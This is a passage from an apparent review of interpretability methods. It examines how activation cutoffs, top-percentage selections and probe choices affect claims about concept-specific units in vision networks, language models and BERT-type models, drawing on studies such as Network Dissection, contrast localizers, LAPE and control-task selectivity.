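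La Rosa and colleagues measured the average IoU of Network Dissection's labels in several networks, and it was always between 0.03 and 0.05. The minimum score thus falls where many units are, which is the situation in which small changes to a cut have the largest effect. In AlexNet the mean was 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and in ResNet18 it was 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the scores followed a bell curve, these shares of units would count as detectors:

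| Minimum IoU | AlexNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.04 | 31% | 63% |
| 0.05 | 16% | 50% |

The figures are rough, since the published means have only two decimals and real scores can't be negative. But they show why a statement such as "31% of the units are detectors" means little on its own. Raising the minimum by 0.01 roughly halves this share, and lowering it by 0.01 increases the share by more than half. The order of the two networks is the same in every row, as Bau and colleagues claimed for the networks they compared. This isn't guaranteed in general, because a network whose scores are all close to 0.045 would have a larger share of detectors than one with more varied scores at a minimum of 0.04, but could have a smaller share at 0.06.

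Network Dissection's best comparison is between two versions of AlexNet. It rotates the space of activations in the last convolutional layer, which replaces the layer's 256 units with random mixtures of them. The rotated layer contains the same information, and a matching change to the next layer would leave the network's output the same, but it had 80% fewer unique detectors. The same two cutoffs applied to both versions, so an overly generous minimum score can't explain the difference. This is good evidence that single units match human concepts better than arbitrary mixtures do. However, the random mixtures still included some detectors, which is another reason not to take the count at face value.

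The ranking of architectures is less secure because it depends on how the detectors are counted, even if changing the minimum score does not alter it. By the number of unique detectors, Zhou and colleagues ranked ResNet first, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But when they divided this number by the number of units in the layer, VGG came first. They acknowledge that the plain count may favour large networks.

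Bau and colleagues also retrained AlexNet from different random starting points and found similar numbers of detectors each time. Similar counts don't establish that a concept's location is stable across networks. Two networks can have the same number of dog detectors in different places, and a network could gain one detector for every one it lost.

### How often a unit is on without its concept

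To use a unit as a detector, a researcher needs to know how often it activates when the concept is absent. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) measured this for the 64 units in the last hidden layer of a scene classifier. They took each unit's label from an earlier study and collected test pictures by searching Google Images for the labels. They set each unit's activation cutoffs as fractions of its highest recorded activation. The table gives the percentage of pictures without the concept that still activate the unit.

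| Unit and label | Any activation | Above 20% of maximum | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 62, "buffet" | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Unit 0, "building" | 72.3% | 39.6% | 12.0% | 2.3% |
| Units 0 and 63 together, "building" | 43.4% | 12.3% | 2.3% | 0.2% |

With the loosest cutoff, the building unit is on for most pictures that don't show a building. Raising the cutoff to 60% of the maximum removes nearly all of these false alarms. Keeping the loosest cutoff but also requiring unit 63 to be on removes about 40% of them. But Dalal and colleagues give the share of correct detections only for the loosest cutoff, where the buffet unit is on for 83.6% of buffets and the building unit for 89.0% of buildings. This share must fall or stay the same as the cutoff rises, and a cutoff at the maximum would prevent all false alarms but miss every buffet, so we can't tell which cutoff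 is best without knowing how much the share falls.

Dalal and colleagues interpret the 12.4% as the highest share of "buffet" detections that will be wrong, but it is the share of pictures without a buffet for which the unit is on. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pictures show a buffet. At the 20% cutoff, the unit is on for about 1,225 of the 9,900 other pictures and for at most 84 of the buffets, so at least 94% of its detections are wrong. At the 60% cutoff, there are still about 82 false alarms, and at best roughly half of the detections are wrong. As with the labelling model for dogs, a low false-positive rate does not ensure that most detections are right when the concept is rare.

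The rate of false alarms also depends on the pictures, so a rate measured on one collection is not a safe limit for another. When Dalal and colleagues repeated the test on pictures from ADE20K, one of the data sets in Broden, the buffet unit exceeded the 20% cutoff in 25.8% of pictures without a buffet, about twice the supposed maximum. For the pair of building units, the rate fell from 12.3% to 5.2%. Of the 33 concepts or combinations they tested at each cutoff, 13 had significantly fewer false alarms on ADE20K at the loosest cutoff and 23 did at the strictest.

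### A case where the cutoff seems to matter less

In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) cut pictures of one class into patches and define a unit's concept as the k patches that activate it most. They then look in the preceding layer for its "core" units, the ones whose removal would change this list of patches the most. Testing every possible set of units would take too long, so they score each earlier unit by how much it contributes to the later unit's activation on the k patches. A separate setting, τ, determines how many of the top-scoring units they keep. They report that the method's performance is relatively insensitive to k, but because k is the number of patches, this result doesn't show whether the number of units kept matters.

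Like the activation cutoff in Network Dissection, k determines how far down a unit's range of activations the researchers look. Their result is compatible with the changes that Zhou and colleagues saw. All of the patches come from pictures that the network assigns to a single class, so a longer list will probably show more of the same things, whereas a looser cutoff on Broden lets in pictures of every kind. τ corresponds to the cut on the ranking, and if it were doubled, the Jaccard overlap between the old and new sets of units would be at most 0.5.

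## Language and reasoning units in language models: the top one per cent

The exact position of the language areas varies from person to person, so neuroscientists have to find them in each brain separately. They use a functional localizer, a short test that compares brain activity in two conditions. For language, a volunteer usually reads sentences in one condition and lists of made-up words in the other. Areas that only process print are about equally active in both, so areas that respond more to the sentences probably deal with words and grammar.

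AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this method to language models in 2024. Models pose the same problem as brains, since the 500th unit of one model has nothing to do with the 500th unit of another. The team kept the 1% of units with the highest t-statistics. Ablating these units damaged the model's language performance more than ablating the same number of other units. The team also tried localizers for reasoning, and Han and colleagues describe the results as mixed.

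The top one per cent is 768 units in GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers with 1,600 outputs each, and 1,310 in Mistral-7B. There is no known reason why the number of units for a skill should grow in proportion to model size.

Later studies also calculate the t-statistic differently. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, average each unit's activation over the whole text and rank units by the signed t-statistic. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* uses only the last token and takes the absolute value of each activation before the t-test. A unit with an activation of about −2 on sentences and −0.5 on made-up words ranks near the bottom under the first method and near the top under the second, so two studies that both keep the top 1% can select different units in the same model.

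### Grammar units at three cuts

The agreement study looked in seven models for the units behind 67 rules of English grammar. For each rule, it used 1,000 sentence pairs from a test called BLiMP, contrasting the correct sentence in each pair with the one that breaks the rule.

To measure stability, the team split the pairs for each rule into two halves and ran the localizer on each. The two top-1% sets shared 63% to 95% of their units, depending on the rule (a Jaccard overlap of 0.46 to 0.91). Random sets would share 1%. The team also took only correct sentences and labelled half of them "incorrect" at random. The shared fraction then dropped to 1.03%. This rules out the possibility that the localizer selects units just because their activations are large or erratic, since it would select those units whatever the labels were.

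However, a program generated the BLiMP sentences from templates, so the two halves are more alike than two independent collections would be. The team also tried a set of 40 sentence pairs that were more natural. Its two halves, with 20 pairs each, agreed less with each other than the full set agreed with BLiMP. Low overlap between halves can therefore result from their small size alone.

The team then ablated the units by setting them to zero and measured how often the model still preferred the correct sentence. The table gives the average drop in accuracy in percentage points.

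| Cut | Loss from top units | Loss from random units | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 5.3 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Top 1% | 7.6 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Top 5% | 15.2 | 12.7 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Ablating the top-ranked units does more damage than ablating random ones at every cutoff, so the finding holds in that sense. But at 5%, ablating random units does 84% as much damage. Widening the cutoff from 1% to 5% adds 7.6 points of damage for the top units and 11.0 points for random units, so the additional top-ranked units are no more important for grammar than random ones. This may partly be a floor effect, because a model that guesses still gets half of the pairs right.

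The drop in accuracy at 1% also varied widely between models. It was 20.9 points in Gemma and 12.7 in Mistral, but averaged only 3.9 in the other five models and was 0.8 in DeepSeek. When the team set the units to an average activation instead of zero, accuracy fell by 7.9 points for the top 1% and 5.8 for random units. The ratio of the two drops therefore fell from 4.5 to 1.4, although the selected units were the same. The team used one average for all units in all layers, which may be an unusual value for many of them and could explain why ablating random units now did so much harm.

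Ablation did not reduce performance more on rules with more stable units, so a high overlap between halves did not predict which units mattered to the model's performance.

The title of *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* states its main conclusion. BLiMP has separate categories for agreement between subject and verb, between determiner and noun ("this dog", "these dogs"), and between a reflexive pronoun and the word it refers to. Top-1% sets from different agreement categories shared 15% to 23% of their units on average, but only 6% to 8% with sets for rules that don't involve agreement. The pattern was similar at 0.5% and 5%.

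One control makes the interpretation less certain. The team replaced a noun or verb in correct sentences with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The units that responded to this change had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement units, which the team considers low enough to conclude that agreement units mainly capture grammar. But this overlap is just below the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement, and well above the overlap between agreement and other grammatical rules. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any unexpected word.

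### A sweep that compares profiles instead of units

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, tested a wider range of cuts. They tried to imitate two language disorders caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and little grammar, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense.

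They trained a model further on transcripts of patients' speech, with 313 samples for Broca's aphasia and 63 for Wernicke's, instead of using a t-test. They scored each component by multiplying its weights by their gradients and adding up the absolute values over the whole training run. A high score means training on this kind of speech relied heavily on the component. In OLMo, a component is a small part of one layer. In OLMoE, it is an expert, one of 64 small networks in each layer, of which the model uses eight for any given word. OLMoE has 1,024 experts in all, so a top-2% cut keeps about 20 experts, each much larger than the single units in other studies.

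To choose the cut, the team ranked all components by importance for each BLiMP category. They then averaged the ranks of the kept components, which gave a profile of the grammar these components support. They calculated profiles for cuts of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 10%, and compared each with the 2% profile using Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two lists are ordered. For cuts from 1% to 5%, the correlation was above 0.85 in both models and for both disorders.

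This shows that the kept components are important for roughly the same grammar at each of these cuts. It doesn't show that the components are the same, and they can't be, because the top 1% contains only half of the top 2%. The sets are also nested, which produces a correlation by itself. If every component had a random profile, the average over k₁ components and the average over a larger set of k₂ that includes them would have an expected correlation of about

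$$\rho\approx\sqrt{\frac{k_1}{k_2}}$$

Shared units alone would give a value of 0.71 for the top 1% and 2%, and 0.63 for the top 2% and 5%. These are the right baselines for the reported values, rather than zero. The reported values are higher, so the profiles have something in common beyond shared units.

Wang and colleagues then disabled up to 2% of the components and gave the models a text version of a clinical test for aphasia, scored from 0 to 100. Clinicians diagnose aphasia below 93.8. The undamaged models scored between 94.0 and 94.8, so a loss of about one point is enough for a "diagnosis". Disabling the selected components lowered the score more than disabling the same number of random ones, which is better evidence than the diagnosis. Whether the two disorders look separate depends on the model. In OLMoE, disabling the Wernicke components lowered the score more than disabling the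 Broca components, whereas in OLMo the two sets ended at similarly low scores.

### Why a conclusion can survive every cut

Han and colleagues tested whether language models are modular, meaning that they use different neurons for different kinds of thinking. They gave six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters up to 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of problems with a small difference that changes the answer, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". As in the Pythia-1b study of plural nouns, a neuron's score includes a gradient, but here the gradient is multiplied by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two problems. If a neuron's activation changes with the digit but doesn't affect the answer, its score is near zero.

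They then measured the Jaccard overlap between the top neurons for each pair of tasks. The last column of the table shows the overlap expected by chance between random sets of the same size.

| Cut | Overlap within a domain | Overlap across domains | Ratio | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 0.05% |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 0.5% |
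| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 2.6% |

At every cut, tasks from the same domain share more neurons than tasks from different domains, and the difference is highly significant. But the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap falls from 5.4 to 1.4 as the cut widens to 5%. Han and colleagues suggest two reasons: wider cuts include less specialized neurons, and larger sets overlap more by chance. Chance explains very little of the fall, because subtracting chance overlap from both figures at 5% only raises the ratio from 1.4 to 1.5. Most of the additional overlap across domains must come from neurons that are important for many tasks.

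Han and colleagues repeated the ablations at all four cutoffs in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, and the results support this. They replaced the activations of one task's top neurons with those from the opposite problem of another task, then measured how many percentage points accuracy on that other task fell.

| Cut | Loss on tasks from the same domain | Loss on tasks from other domains | Ratio | Difference |
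|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| Top 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| Top 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| Top 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

As the cutoff is widened to include more top-ranked units, the ratio falls but the difference grows. Whether the effect appears to weaken or strengthen therefore depends on which measure a researcher uses.

Each widening of the set adds neurons that are less specific to the domain. Ablating the first 0.05% of neurons causes 12.9 times as much damage within their own domain as elsewhere. Adding the neurons between 0.05% and 0.1% increases the damage by 3.3 points within the domain and 0.9 elsewhere, a ratio of 3.8. The ratio is 2.6 for the neurons between 0.1% and 1%, and 1.3 for those between 1% and 5%. These figures are approximate because ablation effects don't add up exactly, but the neurons that make up most of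 the 5% set appear hardly specific to a domain. The set as a whole still looks specific because it includes the top-ranked neurons.

The conclusion that tasks from one domain share more neurons than tasks from different domains can hold at every cut, even though the selected neurons change almost completely. It holds as long as the difference in sharing is above zero, which is all the significance test checks. The 5% set is a hundred times as large as the 0.05% set, so 99% of its neurons are missing from the smaller one. In the largest model, the number of neurons for a single task rises from about 1,260 at the 0.05% cut to about 126,000 at the 5% cut. Any of these cuts is good enough for finding out whether the domains are separate, but not for deciding which neurons to edit.

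The separation is also relative, since even at the strictest cutoff, two tasks from the same domain overlap by 12.8%, which means they share less than a quarter of their neurons.

Two other choices affect the size of the effect as much as the cutoff does. The first is how to average the results. Han and colleagues' headline result is that ablating the top 0.1% of units lowers performance by 25.9 points within a domain and 2.5 across domains, averaged over all six models. Formal reasoning has the largest loss, at 32.0 points, and 20 of the 46 tasks, so it accounts for about two thirds of all pairs within a domain. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be 19.1 points. The loss within social reasoning is 7.9 points, compared with 2.0 on other tasks, and this difference isn't statistically significant.

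The second choice is the type of ablation. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the formal-reasoning neurons' activations with those from the opposite problem lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, compared with 8.0 for setting them to their average and 6.2 for setting them to zero. The first method does the most damage because it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. With all three methods, though, ablating each domain's neurons lowered scores more on that domain's tasks than on others, so this choice too affects the size of the difference more than its direction.

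### Does the contrast isolate the ability?

Selecting the top one per cent of units returns units even when the two sets of texts being compared differ in something other than the ability being studied. Jamaa and colleagues tested two contrasts for this problem in 11 language models and five models that also process images.

The first contrast is for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. It compares ten stories in which a character holds a false belief with ten in which a photograph shows an outdated scene. Both kinds describe something that is no longer true, but only the false-belief stories require thinking about a mind. The second contrast, for mathematical reasoning, compares 100 additions and subtractions of numbers between 100 and 200 with 100 that use numbers up to 20.

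For each contrast, the team ablated the 1% of units with the highest t-statistics, the 1% with the lowest, and a random 1%. They tested the models on three sets of social questions and three sets of mathematical ones. Ablating the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than ablating the two control groups. On a set of competition-style mathematics problems, ablating the bottom units lowered accuracy significantly more than ablating either the top or the random units. On all three sets of social questions, ablating the top mathematics units lowered accuracy more than ablating the top theory-of-mind units.

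The bottom units have strongly negative t-statistics, which means they are clearly more active on the easy sums than on the hard ones, so they may well matter for mathematics. The result would be much stranger if these units were the least active and least involved in the task, as Jamaa and colleagues describe them. Units with a t-statistic close to zero would have been a better control. The comparison with random units doesn't have this problem, but the top units did not pass that test either.

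The theory-of-mind contrast is also very small, with only ten stories of each kind. If no unit in a model distinguished the two kinds, 1% of the units would still have a t-statistic above about 2.55 by chance, and the cut would select them. A unit that responds more to false beliefs by half a standard deviation would have an average t-statistic of only 1.1 and would exceed 2.55 about one time in ten. With 100 stories of each kind, its average would be 3.5, and it would exceed the corresponding 1% threshold almost nine times in ten. The failure of this localizer therefore doesn't show that models lack units for theory of mind.

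In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used larger and more closely matched sets. They had GPT-5 write 100 new stories for each condition, based on material from brain-imaging studies. In one set, both conditions use the same story about two people dividing money, and only the question differs. It is about either what one player believes or how much money she has. The wording of the story therefore can't explain why a unit responds more to one condition than the other.

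They also changed the selection rule so that a unit has to pass a significance test, corrected for the number of units, and only the top 1% remain if more than 1% pass. This rule can return fewer units than a fixed percentage would, or none. For sets with several conditions, they also tried a stricter score, which compares every theory-of-mind condition with every control condition and keeps the lowest t-statistic. A unit with a t-statistic of 9 for false beliefs and 1 for desires gets a score of 1, whereas pooling the conditions could give it a high score. The proportion of units that both scores selected was 0.50 for one set of stories and 0.66 for another, but the damage from ablation did not differ credibly between the two scores.

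The team used ten-fold cross-validation to check how robust the localization was. In each round, they selected units on 90% of the stories and tested whether these units' activations still differed between conditions on the remaining 10%. The difference was significant in at least eight of the ten rounds for the simple score, and in five to seven for the stricter one.

This is a useful test of whether the selected units respond to new stories, but it doesn't measure whether the same units are selected each time, since each round could select a different set that passes. Comparing the sets wouldn't settle whether the selection is stable, because any two rounds share 80 of every 100 stories, and that overlap alone would tend to make the sets similar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* uses a harder test, which splits the sentences into two halves with none in common.

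Tsvilodub and colleagues found that ablating the selected units reduced accuracy on theory-of-mind questions, averaged over 20 models and all localizers. The loss was 0.25 on the scale of their statistical model, only 0.06 more than the loss from ablating control units, which they chose for having t-statistics close to zero. When they analysed each localizer separately, only those based on false beliefs and on money games clearly did more damage than their controls. Ablating these units also made the models worse at tracking where objects are in a story. Many false-belief questions require that skill, so the contrast may have found units for following a story and not specifically for thinking about minds.

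### Neurons for a single language

A localizer with two conditions can't easily find neurons that are specific to one of many languages, since a neuron that prefers Czech to English might respond to Polish as well. The best-known score for this purpose is LAPE, short for language activation probability entropy, which Tang, Luo and colleagues introduced in *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024). For each neuron and each language k, they measure the share of tokens pₖ on which the neuron's activation is above zero. They divide these shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and calculate the entropy:

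$$p'_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j},\qquad \text{LAPE}=-\sum_k p'_k\ln p'_k$$

The entropy is low if the neuron is active mostly in one language and high if it is equally active in all of them. For example, a neuron that is active for 40% of Czech tokens and 2% of tokens in each of four other languages would have a LAPE score of 0.68, whereas a neuron equally active in all five would score 1.61.

The method uses three percentile cutoffs, each of which affects which neurons count as "Czech neurons". The first removes neurons that are hardly ever active, by requiring at least one of a neuron's activation shares to be in the top 5% of all the shares in the model. For example, it removes a neuron that is on for 0.4% of Czech tokens and 0.02% of tokens in each other language, even though that neuron also scores 0.68. The second keeps the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. The third assigns each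 of these to every language in which its activation share is in the same top 5%, so one neuron can belong to several languages.

The result also depends on the choice of languages. If we add Serbo-Croatian to the example and the neuron is also active on 40% of its tokens, the score rises from 0.68 to 1.06 and the neuron may no longer qualify. Such overlap is realistic. When the agreement study ran its localizer on subject–verb agreement in 90 languages, the top-1% sets for Czech and Serbo-Croatian shared 72% of their units in Gemma, while those for Tamil and Breton shared none.

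LAPE measures how selectively a neuron activates, but not how much the model relies on it. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared both kinds of score on 17 models from five families, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Their main score again multiplies a neuron's activation by a gradient, this time the gradient of the model's prediction error in a language. They ablated the top neurons for Chinese and for English, and measured how much the error rose on new sentences in both languages.

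Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but ablating the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. In Llama-3.1-70B, ablating the English neurons even hurt Chinese more than English. Researchers who study brain damage call it a double dissociation when damage to one area impairs one skill more than another, and damage to a second area does the reverse. By this standard, only five of the 17 models have separate neurons for the two languages.

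A weaker test, which checks only whether the sum of the two selectivities is above zero, gives a positive result in all 17. In Llama-3.1-70B, the Chinese neurons have a selectivity of 8.8 and the English neurons one of −4.2, so the sum is 4.6. The model passes, although its English neurons are not specific to English. The asymmetry may arise because many models learn mostly from English text and use the same neurons for English and other languages, but the audit did not test this.

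The asymmetry also depends on the score. Wu and colleagues reranked the neurons in nine of the models by how much more active they are in one language than in the other. Under this score, the Chinese and English neurons were each selective in seven of the nine models. They call this a flip, though by these counts the advantage of Chinese disappears rather than reverses. Changing the share of neurons ablated made much less difference, and the Chinese effect under the gradient score was stable across the shares they tried. Varying only the share would therefore have made the asymmetry look robust. Since LAPE is also based on activity, its neurons may differ from those that a gradient score would select.

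### Selection effects in the rest of the audit

Wu and colleagues found a similar problem with neurons that respond to numbers. They gave the models the numbers from 1 to 40 and looked for neurons whose activation depends on the size of the number. Some neurons become steadily more or less active as the number grows, while others are most active for a medium-sized number. When the team ranked neurons by their linear correlation with the number, the top of the list contained only the first type. A neuron that peaks in the middle has a low linear correlation however precisely it responds, so its absence from the top of the list is weak evidence about the models. When the team used a score that allows for curved relationships, neurons that peak in the middle appeared in every model. They were common among the top 30 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral families but rare or absent in the top 30 in Qwen.

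The audit also covers steering, in which researchers add a pattern of activations to a model to make it talk about a concept such as Paris. With the same setting for every model, steering seemed to work better in larger Qwen models. But that setting ranged from 12% to 27% of a model's usual activation strength, with no clear relation to size. After the team adjusted the strength for each model and chose the layer using separate concepts, they found no significant trend, although their data could not rule out a moderate one. A top-1% cut has a similar weakness when researchers compare models, because the same percentage may not capture the same part of what each model uses for a task.

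In all 17 models, Wu and colleagues could estimate the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations, with an R² between 0.43 and 0.68. They used all the activations in a layer together, so they didn't have to rank or select any units.

The first estimates for selected single neurons were much too high. In one model, the best neurons for individual concepts separated texts with and without the concept by about six standard deviations on the data used to choose them. On new data, the separation was about two standard deviations, and for several concepts it was lower than for made-up concepts used as a control.

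## Grammar in BERT-type models: when a good probe hides a bad ranking

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, reads a whole sentence at once and predicts words that are missing from it. Researchers have often studied single units in BERT and its relatives, and they usually judged a ranking of these units by the accuracy of a probe on the top k. Antverg and Belinkov object that this accuracy depends on the quality of the probe as well as on which units the ranking puts first, so a good probe can be accurate even when the ranking is bad.

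### Three rankings and two probes

Antverg and Belinkov studied multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a similar multilingual model. Both have 768 units per layer. The concepts were 13 attributes of words, such as number, gender and tense, in nine languages. They used layers 2, 7 and 12 of each model. Because not every language has every attribute, this gave 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer.

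They compared three rankings. The linear ranking comes from the weights of a linear probe, which has one weight for each pair of unit and attribute value (such as past or present). A unit's score is the average of its absolute weights. An earlier version gave each value an equal share of the top places. If ten units matter for one value and only two for another, its top ten has five units for each value, so three irrelevant units rank above five relevant ones.

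The Gaussian ranking comes from *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020). For each value z, a Gaussian probe estimates the mean activation μ of every unit and the covariance Σ, which describes how the units vary together. It assumes that activations follow a normal distribution, and assigns a word to the value under which its activations are most probable. For a set of units C with activations h_C, this probability is

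$$p(z\mid h_C)\propto p(z)\,\mathcal N(h_C;\ \mu_{z,C},\ \Sigma_{z,C})$$

A single fit to all 768 units contains a probe for every subset of them. The probe for three particular units, for example, requires only their means and covariances from that fit. This makes a greedy search practical. The search first picks the unit with the best probe of its own, then the unit that most improves the probe when added to the first, and so on. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) points out that choosing 50 units this way would take more than 37,000 training runs if the probe had to be retrained for every candidate set.

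Antverg and Belinkov introduced the third ranking and called it "probeless". It uses only q(z), the mean activation of a unit on words with value z, and adds up the differences between values:

$$r_n=\sum_{z,z'}\left|q_n(z)-q_n(z')\right|$$

For an attribute with two values, the order is the same as for the absolute difference of means.

The team also reversed each ranking and added a random one, for a total of seven rankings. They then measured the accuracy of both the linear and the Gaussian probe on the top k units of each ranking, for k up to 150.

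### How a random ranking can win

A hypothetical example shows why every ranking needs to be tested with every probe. Suppose two probes each use 50 units, taken from either a good ranking or a random one.

| | Good ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger probe | 95% | 90% |
| Weaker probe | 88% | 80% |

We can compare rankings within a row and probes within a column. A study that tests each ranking only with its own probe compares figures that differ in both ranking and probe. If the stronger probe came with the random ranking and the weaker one with the good ranking, the random ranking would score 90% and the good one 88%, so the random ranking would look better.

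This happened in the real data. In almost half of the 156 combinations, as expected, every ranking gave higher accuracy than random units, and random units gave higher accuracy than every reversed ranking. In a second group, the Gaussian probe was so strong that, beyond a certain number of units, it was more accurate with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear probe was with its own best units.

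In the third group, the linear probe did better with random or reversed units than the Gaussian probe did with its own ranking. The Gaussian probe's accuracy soon levelled off and sometimes fell as k grew, in some cases below the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. Adding a unit can't remove information from the set, so the probe must be causing any drop in accuracy. The likely cause is its assumption that units are normally distributed, since few or none of the informative units in these cases are.

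All three rankings were informative. Over all the combinations, each probe was significantly more accurate with any of them than with random units, and significantly more accurate with random units than with a reversed ranking.

Stańczak and colleagues compared probes on the same randomly chosen units, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the probes. They drew 100 subsets at each of five sizes, from 10 to 500 units. They also trained a new probe on subsets that changed throughout training, so that it would learn to work with any subset. This probe generally extracted more information about the attributes than the Gaussian or linear probe did.

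### Selectivity and memorization

A probe can do well by recognizing individual words. The activations for "the" usually identify the word, so a probe trained on that word can label it a determiner without using anything the model encodes about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this ability. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label out of 45, the number of part-of-speech tags in their data, and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only learn them by memorizing which word has which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

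$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on real labels}-\text{accuracy on random labels}$$

The table shows their results for ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. The two non-linear probes have a hidden layer between the activations and the output.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
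| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real labels, but the one with the large hidden layer can memorize nearly everything. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change where a concept seems to be. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer only because that layer makes words easier to identify.

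Antverg and Belinkov found that the linear probe was significantly more selective than the Gaussian probe in every combination, whichever ranking was used to choose the units. They conclude that the Gaussian probe memorizes words. Most of the combinations for parts of speech were in the second group, where the Gaussian probe was strongest. This fits their explanation, because many parts of speech, such as pronouns and determiners, consist of a few frequent words that a probe can memorize.

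*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), however, criticizes selectivity because a control task always gives "love" the same label, whereas in real text it can be a noun or a verb. The best model for such a task simply memorizes each word's label, which would lead to mistakes on real grammar. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74.5% accuracy on random labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. By that measure, it was the least selective of the probes compared, but another test in the same paper, which used a randomized model as the baseline, suggested the opposite.

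Low selectivity therefore shows that a probe can memorize, but not that it did so on the real labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise says that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe memorized the labels or used information in the model's representations. For the Gaussian probe, the evidence from parts of speech makes memorization likely, but low selectivity alone would not.

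A control task is more useful when it targets a suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early steps work more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, so that position is the only cue left for predicting them. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

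### The better ranking depends on k

Using the same probe with each ranking allows a fair comparison of the rankings. For small sets of units, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own, which became better only as the number of units grew. When each probe used its own ranking, the Gaussian pair was significantly better at 10 and 50 units, and the linear pair at 150. The probeless ranking usually did worse than both the others.

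The greedy search explains part of this. Suppose two units have almost identical activations and both separate singular from plural well, while a third is weaker but correctly classifies some words that the first two get wrong. A ranking by difference of means puts the two similar units first. The greedy search picks one of them and then the third, because the other similar unit adds almost nothing. This helps most when the set is small, because a redundant unit then takes up a larger share of it.

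For larger sets, the search has more opportunities to go wrong, because it never revisits earlier choices and the number of sets it hasn't examined grows at each step. It also tends to leave out informative units whose activations don't follow a normal distribution, because it scores them inaccurately. The best method for finding tense units, for example, therefore depends on k. A study that reports only k = 10 and one that reports only k = 150 could correctly recommend different methods.

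The ranking also affects conclusions about the model. With the probeless ranking, the top units for number in Spanish and number in French overlap heavily, which suggests that multilingual BERT reuses units across languages. With the Gaussian ranking, the top 100 units for the same attribute in different languages have almost none in common. Yet Stańczak and colleagues, who also used a greedy search on multilingual BERT but with their new probe, report a strong overlap between languages, especially for number and gender. The lack of overlap with the Gaussian probe is therefore weak evidence that the languages use separate units.

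### Units that a probe can read and units that the model uses

To test whether the model relies on the top-ranked units, Antverg and Belinkov changed those units and looked at the words the model then produced. They compared the same seven rankings in English, Spanish and French, the languages for which they had a program that could analyse the output.

When the team ablated units by setting them to zero, the model still produced the same words with about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2 ablated, or 200 to 300 in the later layers. With 600 to 700 units ablated, it mostly produced meaningless punctuation. There was no clear difference between the rankings, and for some attributes a reversed ranking did better than the original. This may be partly because the team didn't hide any words. The model only had to reproduce a word it had just read, which it can probably do from many different subsets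 of its units.

They then tried a method they call translation, which pushes the units from one value of the attribute towards another:

$$h'_n=h_n+\alpha_n\,\bigl(q_n(z')-q_n(z)\bigr)$$

The factor α is 8 for the top-ranked unit and falls to 0 for the last. An intervention on tense succeeds if the model produces the same verb in a different tense, such as "made" instead of "makes", but not if it produces a different verb, such as "prepared". For gender in Spanish, translating the top 50 probeless units in layer 2 changed 49% of the words, and 37% changed in the intended way. Ablating the same units changed only 1%, none in the intended way.

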